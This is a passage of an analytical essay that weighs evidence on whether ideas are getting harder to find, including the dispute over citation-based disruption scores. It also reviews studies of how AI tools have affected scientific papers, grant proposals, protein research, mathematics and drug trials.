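"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. An industry that spends $1 billion on research when these workers earn $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers. If spending rises only because salaries do, the number stays the same.

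Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown by about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each researcher contributes, on average, less than one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

| Area | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
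| Computer chips | Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% |
| New drugs | Number approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% |

The larger fall for corn comes from counting only research on better seeds, and the smaller one from also counting research on protecting crops. For cancer, the small fall comes from measuring research effort by the number of papers, and the large one from measuring it by the number of clinical trials. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose slightly when research on protecting crops was included.

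The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. With Jones's estimate of φ for chips, 0.8, each doubling takes only about 15% more researchers than the one before. The industry needed 18 times as many because it achieved about 21 doublings. In the economy as a whole, where φ is about −2, each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as many researchers as the one before.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. A 35% increase adds 700 transistors to a chip with 2,000 and 700 million to a chip with 2 billion, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because they want to explain exponential growth, which they claim has become harder to sustain. A Progress Forum post, *Draft for comment*, says that people outside academic economics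 often misunderstand this, and argues that progress need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find.

Economic growth is also a poor measure of ideas. The discovery that the universe is expanding added almost nothing to growth, and growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as workers moving into jobs that are hard to automate. Measuring progress in chips, crops or lives saved avoids much of this problem, but each measure tracks progress in only one direction, which was Nielsen's complaint about such studies. Bloom and colleagues partly answer that complaint by also studying firms, which can switch to new products, and they find that research productivity is falling in firms too.

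### Counting disruptive papers

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in citations instead. They analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They reasoned that when a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing the work it drew on. When it builds on older work, they will tend to cite both. For each paper they calculated

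CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper or its references. If six cite only the paper, one cites both and three cite only the references, the score is (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5. If one cites only the paper, six cite both and three cite only the references, the score is (1 − 6)/10, or −0.5. The scale runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that disrupts it.

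James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 after five years. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences, with the steepest falls in the early decades. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also gave way to "improve" and "enhance" in paper titles.

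### Missing references and longer lists

A paper with no references can't have any papers counted under B or R, so it scores a perfect 1 once it is cited. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with perfect scores in the data. A software fault had hidden them from Park and colleagues' charts of the scores, but they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references and a perfect score, and found that 93 did have references. These errors were more common for older papers, which made old science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues left out the perfect scores, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank.

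*Nature* published their criticism in August 2026 under a milder title, which says faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says almost all of the decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that even with their critics' own correction, the average score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found serious faults in the other database. About a fifth of the works they could check were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, and it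 had the correct references for 45 of those.

Both sides can be right about their main point. A fall of 0.082 is far too large to be due to chance, but it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences and about a sixth of that in the social sciences. The comparison is rough because the smaller figure also adjusts for other changes in how people cite. Outsiders can't easily settle the rest of the dispute because, as Curry and Waltman (2026) point out in *Disruption eruption*, Park and colleagues were not allowed to share part of their data, which came from a commercial database.

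Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a different problem. Scientists now list more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite at least one of those references too, just by chance. Suppose a citing paper has a 3% chance of also citing any given reference. With 10 references, 74% of citing papers will cite none of them. With 40, only 30% will. Leaving R aside, the score falls from 0.47 to −0.41, although the research is no less original.

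According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that the Petersen team's data start in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and leave out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations.

Wu and colleagues, including the three who wrote the original study, list 105 studies of the question and report that most found a decline. Some don't use citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. The patent study is useful evidence, but a decline in woodblock prints is weak evidence of one in physics. The 105 studies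 are also not fully independent, since many apply versions of the same index to overlapping data.

It's also doubtful that the index measures breakthroughs. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) uses data from another study to rank countries by their share of papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. One possible reason is that researchers in some countries cite local work instead of the international papers it drew on. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the index doesn't count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. The index may still pick up changes in how scientists use earlier work, but a lower average score doesn't establish that they make fewer important discoveries.

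### Comparing Nobel Prizes

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, dating from the 1910s to the 1980s, and asked which was more important. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, scientists in physics, chemistry and medicine rated earlier and later discoveries about equally, although science had far more people and money by the end of that period.

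The survey avoids the problems with citations, but scientists may overrate old discoveries that they learned about as students. It also covers only the few discoveries that win prizes, and the best of a large group need not be much better than the best of a small one. If the importance of discoveries followed a bell curve, the best of 10,000 would be only about 0.6 of a standard deviation above the best of 1,000. So the number of important discoveries could have grown a lot without the prizewinning ones becoming much more important.

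Recent prizes are just as hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Matt Clancy, which found that about 90% of the papers behind the 1970 prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only 50% were. Scientists may now make fewer great discoveries, or committees may take longer to recognise them or have a longer queue of worthy candidates for the same number of prizes.

### Progress per researcher and total progress

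There is much stronger evidence that progress per researcher has fallen than that total progress has slowed. The number of researchers working on computer chips grew 18-fold while each achieved about an eighteenth as much, so chips kept improving at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort across the American economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity growth is therefore a little over half what it was in the 1930s, when it was unusually fast.

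The disruption data show a similar pattern. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. That share can shrink simply because more ordinary papers are published, which need not slow science.

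Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that the decline in progress is clear relative to the people and money involved but less clear in total. This weakens the argument that more research effort does harm, because total progress seems to have held up fairly well while effort multiplied. But it also gives little reason to expect progress to grow in proportion to effort.

### What each cause would mean for AI

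The most popular explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. If so, AI would give science a boost that fades unless research effort keeps growing. Park and colleagues doubt this explanation because disruption fell at similar rates in very different fields, which are unlikely to have run out of easy discoveries together. Their argument is now much weaker, since errors shared by a whole database would also produce similar declines in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people have repeatedly declared a field finished just before a revolution, as with physics in the 1890s, and they share Nielsen's view that new fields keep opening. The exceptions that Wu and colleagues list fit this view, since disruption rose in AI research after 2014 and in fetal surgery, both of which are young or fast-changing.

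If science is slowing because researchers must learn more before they can contribute, AI is more likely to help, since it can take over much of the learning. Park and colleagues link the fall in disruption to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work, which is what we would expect if scientists didn't have time to master more. If AI reduces how much they must learn, researchers should draw on more distant fields and make important discoveries earlier in their careers. Neither change would follow if the only problem were a shortage of easy discoveries.

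If a surplus of papers has slowed science, however, AI that writes more of them could slow it further. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing fields at different sizes. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. When it published 100,000, they received 16.7%. In large fields the same papers also tended to stay at the top from year to year, and new papers seldom rose gradually. Chu and Evans concluded that publishing too many papers keeps attention on work that is already established. But fields grew during the same decades in which scientists began to use search engines and list more references, so their size may not be the only cause. If Chu and Evans are right, AI-written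 papers would do the most harm in the largest fields.

The economic data can't show how much of the slowdown comes from crowding of this kind. In the growth equation, crowding shows up as a low λ and harder discoveries as a low φ. If effort grows by 4% a year, long-run growth is 1.3% both with λ = 1 and φ = −2 and with λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.25. But a tenfold rise in effort would at first speed up discovery tenfold in the first case and only 1.8 times in the second, though both would eventually have 2.15 times as much knowledge as without the rise. For extra effort to slow discovery, λ would have to be below zero. A strongly negative value is hard to reconcile with the past, because a λ of −0.5 would have cut American growth by almost 80% as research effort rose 23-fold, even if discoveries had not become any harder.

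Scientific careers may also reward safe work too much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Rzhetsky and colleagues, which found that biomedical researchers increasingly concentrate on molecules already known to be important, although riskier experiments would be more likely to lead to breakthroughs. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the particle named after him, said he would not get an academic job today because universities would not consider him productive enough.

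AI could make risky research more attractive by reducing the time lost when a project fails. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a major discovery and takes three years. Nine out of ten researchers who try it will have little to show for those years. If AI cuts the time to three weeks, one researcher can try ten such projects in thirty weeks, with a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But a researcher whose university judges them by how many papers they publish could use the same AI and the same thirty weeks to publish many safe papers instead.

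## What AI has done to research so far

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). Early-career scientists who used AI could expect to lead a research project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. The study covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, fewer than one in a hundred.

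AI may not have caused this success. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues also count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one paper that uses AI, which makes those with more papers more likely to qualify. If every paper had a 2% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 64% chance of counting as an AI user, while one with 5 papers would have a 10% chance. AI users would then have more papers on average even if AI made no difference. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause.

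### A narrower range of topics

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics that AI research covers. They used a program that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled papers from each field and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred smaller fields.

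The main reason seems to be the availability of data. A topic's popularity or funding had almost no bearing on how much scientists used AI to study it, but they used AI much more where data were plentiful. That would leave out many young fields and questions about origins, where there is little to measure.

Papers that cited the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many teams gather around a popular finding and some do nearly the same work without knowing it.

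The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show whether science as a whole has narrowed since AI arrived. Science as a whole would cover less ground only if AI papers replaced more varied ones, rather than adding to what scientists would have published anyway. So far, AI papers are a small part of the total. Most of them used older kinds of machine learning, although the early data on language models look similar.

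*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and were cited more in both the short and the long term. The results depended heavily on how scientists used AI, and papers that adapted it to their own field did well on both novelty and citations. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because each paper can be more unusual while the papers as a group concentrate in fewer areas.

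### More papers and a lost sign of quality

Language models have made papers much easier to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify language model users, they asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and recorded how the wording changed. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first abstract that showed the same changes.

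After adopting a language model, scientists posted more papers than similar scientists who hadn't, by 36% in the archive that covers physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because language models save more time for people who write in a second language.

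The method may exaggerate the increase. A scientist in a productive spell posts more papers, so at least one of them is more likely to set off the detector. The study would then date the start of AI use to a time when the scientist was already writing more. The detector also misses heavily edited AI text, and it can't identify which author of a paper used the AI.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a clearer change in the link between complex writing and publication. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex writing had stopped being a sign of good research, though this doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. Editors may now rely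 more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers whom language models help most.

The evidence on reading is more encouraging. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that search tools push scientists towards papers that are already famous. Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people read through Bing and Google before and after February 2023, when Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing. Bing's users began to open books 26% more often, relative to Google's, and to read slightly newer and less-cited papers. Scientists who adopted language models also began to cite works that were about five months newer on average and no more famous than before. The Bing comparison is useful because readers didn't choose when the chatbot arrived, although the chatbot may also have attracted different people to Bing.

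### Safer grant proposals

Scientists also use language models to write grant proposals, so AI could narrow research before it begins. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied proposals to the two main American funders of basic research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had every proposal that two large universities submitted for 2021 to 2025, including the rejected ones, and public records of every grant the agencies awarded.

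Qian and colleagues measured how far each proposal's subject was from the projects that the same agency had funded the year before, then compared proposals by the same researcher that contained different amounts of AI-written text. Going from fairly light to fairly heavy use of AI moved a funded NSF project about 5 places out of 100 towards the most typical, and an NIH project about 4. AI's stock phrases don't seem to be the cause, because the scores stayed almost the same when the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science.

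At the NIH, heavier use of AI was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers from funded projects, but no clear increase in papers among the most-cited 5%. At the NSF, AI use had no detectable association with funding or the number of papers.

These are correlations, and researchers may use AI mainly when they are writing up a safe idea. The study also covers only the first year or two of each grant, which is too early to identify most of the important papers. And a higher success rate for some applicants doesn't necessarily mean more science, because the NIH has a limited budget, and when AI helps one researcher win a grant, another may lose it.

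### AlphaFold in the laboratory

AlphaFold is a good test of how AI affects experiments, because it does one clearly defined job and arrived suddenly. Measuring the structure of one protein can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, biologists got free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. If predictions could replace experiments, biologists should have measured fewer structures afterwards.

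Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which biologists measured new protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold. Biologists used its predictions to help with their experiments rather than replace them. Working out a structure from laboratory data is easier with a similar one as a starting point, and AlphaFold could supply one for proteins unlike any that biologists had measured. They may also have kept measuring structures because they didn't yet trust the predictions, or because it was the work they had trained for.

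Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million scientific papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 deposited 45 to 49% more structures in the public database. Innovation Growth Lab calls the assessment independent, but Google DeepMind commissioned and supported it.

The increase among AlphaFold users is hard to reconcile with a total that barely changed. If future users had been depositing a third of all structures, and AlphaFold then made them 47% more productive, the total would have risen by about 16%. Since it hardly rose, either other laboratories deposited fewer structures or the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold were already the most productive. If the second explanation is right, much of the 45 to 49% difference existed before they used AlphaFold.

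Hill and Stein also looked at the research that builds on protein structures, using 570,000 of the better-studied proteins. Only 8% of these had a measured structure before AlphaFold. For that 8%, a prediction added little, but for the rest it was the first structure anyone had seen. Research on proteins without a measured structure rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on the others. Interest might have been shifting towards these proteins anyway, but the new papers about them were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

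This comparison is stronger evidence than a comparison of AI users with other scientists, because it doesn't depend on who chose to use AI. But we can't tell from it whether biologists did more research in total. If each group of proteins had 100 papers a year before AlphaFold, a relative rise of 20% could mean 100 papers on one group and 120 on the other, or 91 and 109, which would leave the total unchanged. In either case, AlphaFold broadened the range of proteins that biologists study, whereas Hao and colleagues found that AI narrowed research. The results may differ because AlphaFold supplied new information about proteins for which there had been very little.

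Hill and Stein found no increase in drug research in the three years after AlphaFold's release, as measured by tests of small molecules on proteins that had gained their first structure. The data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep secret. Hill and Stein think biologists need to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can develop drugs that target them.

### Hours saved and ideas waiting

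Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in the United States and Britain about where AI had helped. Their paper, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), also drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research.

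About 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

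Saving seven hours a week is a useful but modest gain. A scientist who works 45 hours a week can now do the same work in 38, which is equivalent to 18% more research effort. In the growth equation, with Jones's estimates for the American economy, a one-time rise of 18% in everybody's effort would eventually leave knowledge about 6% higher. That is about four years of progress at the old rate, before subtracting the time spent on checking.

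The figures are also scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users. The survey did not measure whether the hypotheses waiting to be tested were any good, as Codreanu explained to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. He suspects that many are worth considering. If most are weak, the backlog shows only that hypotheses have become easier to produce. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most also said it had broadened their research agendas.

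AI can suggest a hypothesis long before scientists can prove it. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés gave the problem to Google DeepMind's AI agent, Co-Scientist. Within two days it produced five possible explanations and ranked the team's hypothesis first. It might have saved the team years of looking for the right idea, but they would still have had to run experiments to find out which of the five was right. Robots can't yet do most of that work. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can automate mainly some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

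Other AI companies have studied how scientists use their products. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. These expectations and scenarios don't measure progress, and people who have signed up for an AI service are likely to be hopeful about it.

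A randomised experiment would be much better evidence, but MIT has disavowed the paper that seemed to give economists one. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. It described a company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, they went on to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research contained in the paper", according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The paper was tempting to rely on before anyone else had checked the data because it claimed to solve the main problem with the other studies.

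### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest evidence of faster progress, because people can count the problems that AI has helped to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI, or people with a lot of help from it, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the annual rate was 16 times the previous record of four in a year.

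Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs that something is always true. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, or roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. They put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the total comes to between $1,000 and $11,000 per result, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

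Solved problems are a much better measure of progress than papers are, but how often a problem comes up reflects its fame more than its importance. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, doesn't know of any direct practical use for the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but the improvement is too small to matter in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still expects practical uses once people or AI systems understand the new ideas well enough to apply them.

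We also can't tell from the count how long the new pace will last. At 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months, though they are probably harder. After that, progress would depend on how quickly mathematicians and AI find new questions worth asking, which a list of old problems doesn't measure.

### An AI-designed drug in trials

Confirming a discovery can take much longer in medicine than in mathematics. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The company used AI to find the drug, which is intended to treat a disease that scars the lungs, and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe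 out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks, while it fell by an average of 20 millilitres among patients on a placebo. But each group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference was very uncertain.

The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico first tested the drug in people in 2021, so even if AI found the molecule quickly, human trials would have taken eight or nine years in all.

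Even a success would be weak evidence about AI-designed drugs in general. Suppose 60% of ordinary drugs succeed in Phase 3, and AI-designed drugs would succeed 75% of the time if AI were better at choosing them and 60% if it made no difference. One success would then be only 1.25 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Researchers will need results from dozens of drugs to tell whether AI chooses better.

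### Which position the findings favour

| Finding | Position it favours | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers cover a narrower range of topics | Slowdown | 1980–2025, mostly older kinds of AI |
| Scientists write more papers, and good prose no longer signals good research | Slowdown | Up to June 2024 |
| AI search leads readers to newer and less famous work | Lasting speed-up | Up to June 2024 |
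| AI-assisted proposals are closer to what agencies already fund | Slowdown | 2023–2025 |
| Biologists study more neglected proteins, but early drug research hasn't followed | Temporary burst | From 2021 |
| Scientists save time, but untested hypotheses pile up | Temporary burst | About two years |
| 32 of the 100 most-discussed mathematics problems fall | Lasting speed-up | Six months |
| An AI-designed drug still needs years of trials | Temporary burst | One drug, from 2021 |

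The mathematics count is the strongest of these findings, but it comes from a field where a computer can check a proof without laboratory experiments. The evidence for a slowdown is mostly about what scientists write and which topics they choose, and none of it shows that they are making fewer important discoveries.

The studies of papers and grants can't measure the pace of science, because they compare people who use AI with people who don't, or compare proposals by how much AI-written text they contain. The groups being compared could all be speeding up or slowing down together. Even Hao and colleagues' 45 years of data show only how AI research differs from other research.

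The other findings cover too little time to show whether AI gives research effort a one-time boost or makes it grow faster for good. Consider two scenarios that both start with knowledge growing by 1.3% a year. In the first, AI doubles research effort once, and effort then grows by 4% a year, as it did before. In the second, AI makes effort grow by 30% a year from the start. With Jones's estimates, after two and a half years knowledge is growing by about 2.4% a year in the first scenario and 2.5% in the second, and no existing measure of scientific progress is precise enough to tell these apart. After 25 years, the rates are 1.6% and 10%.
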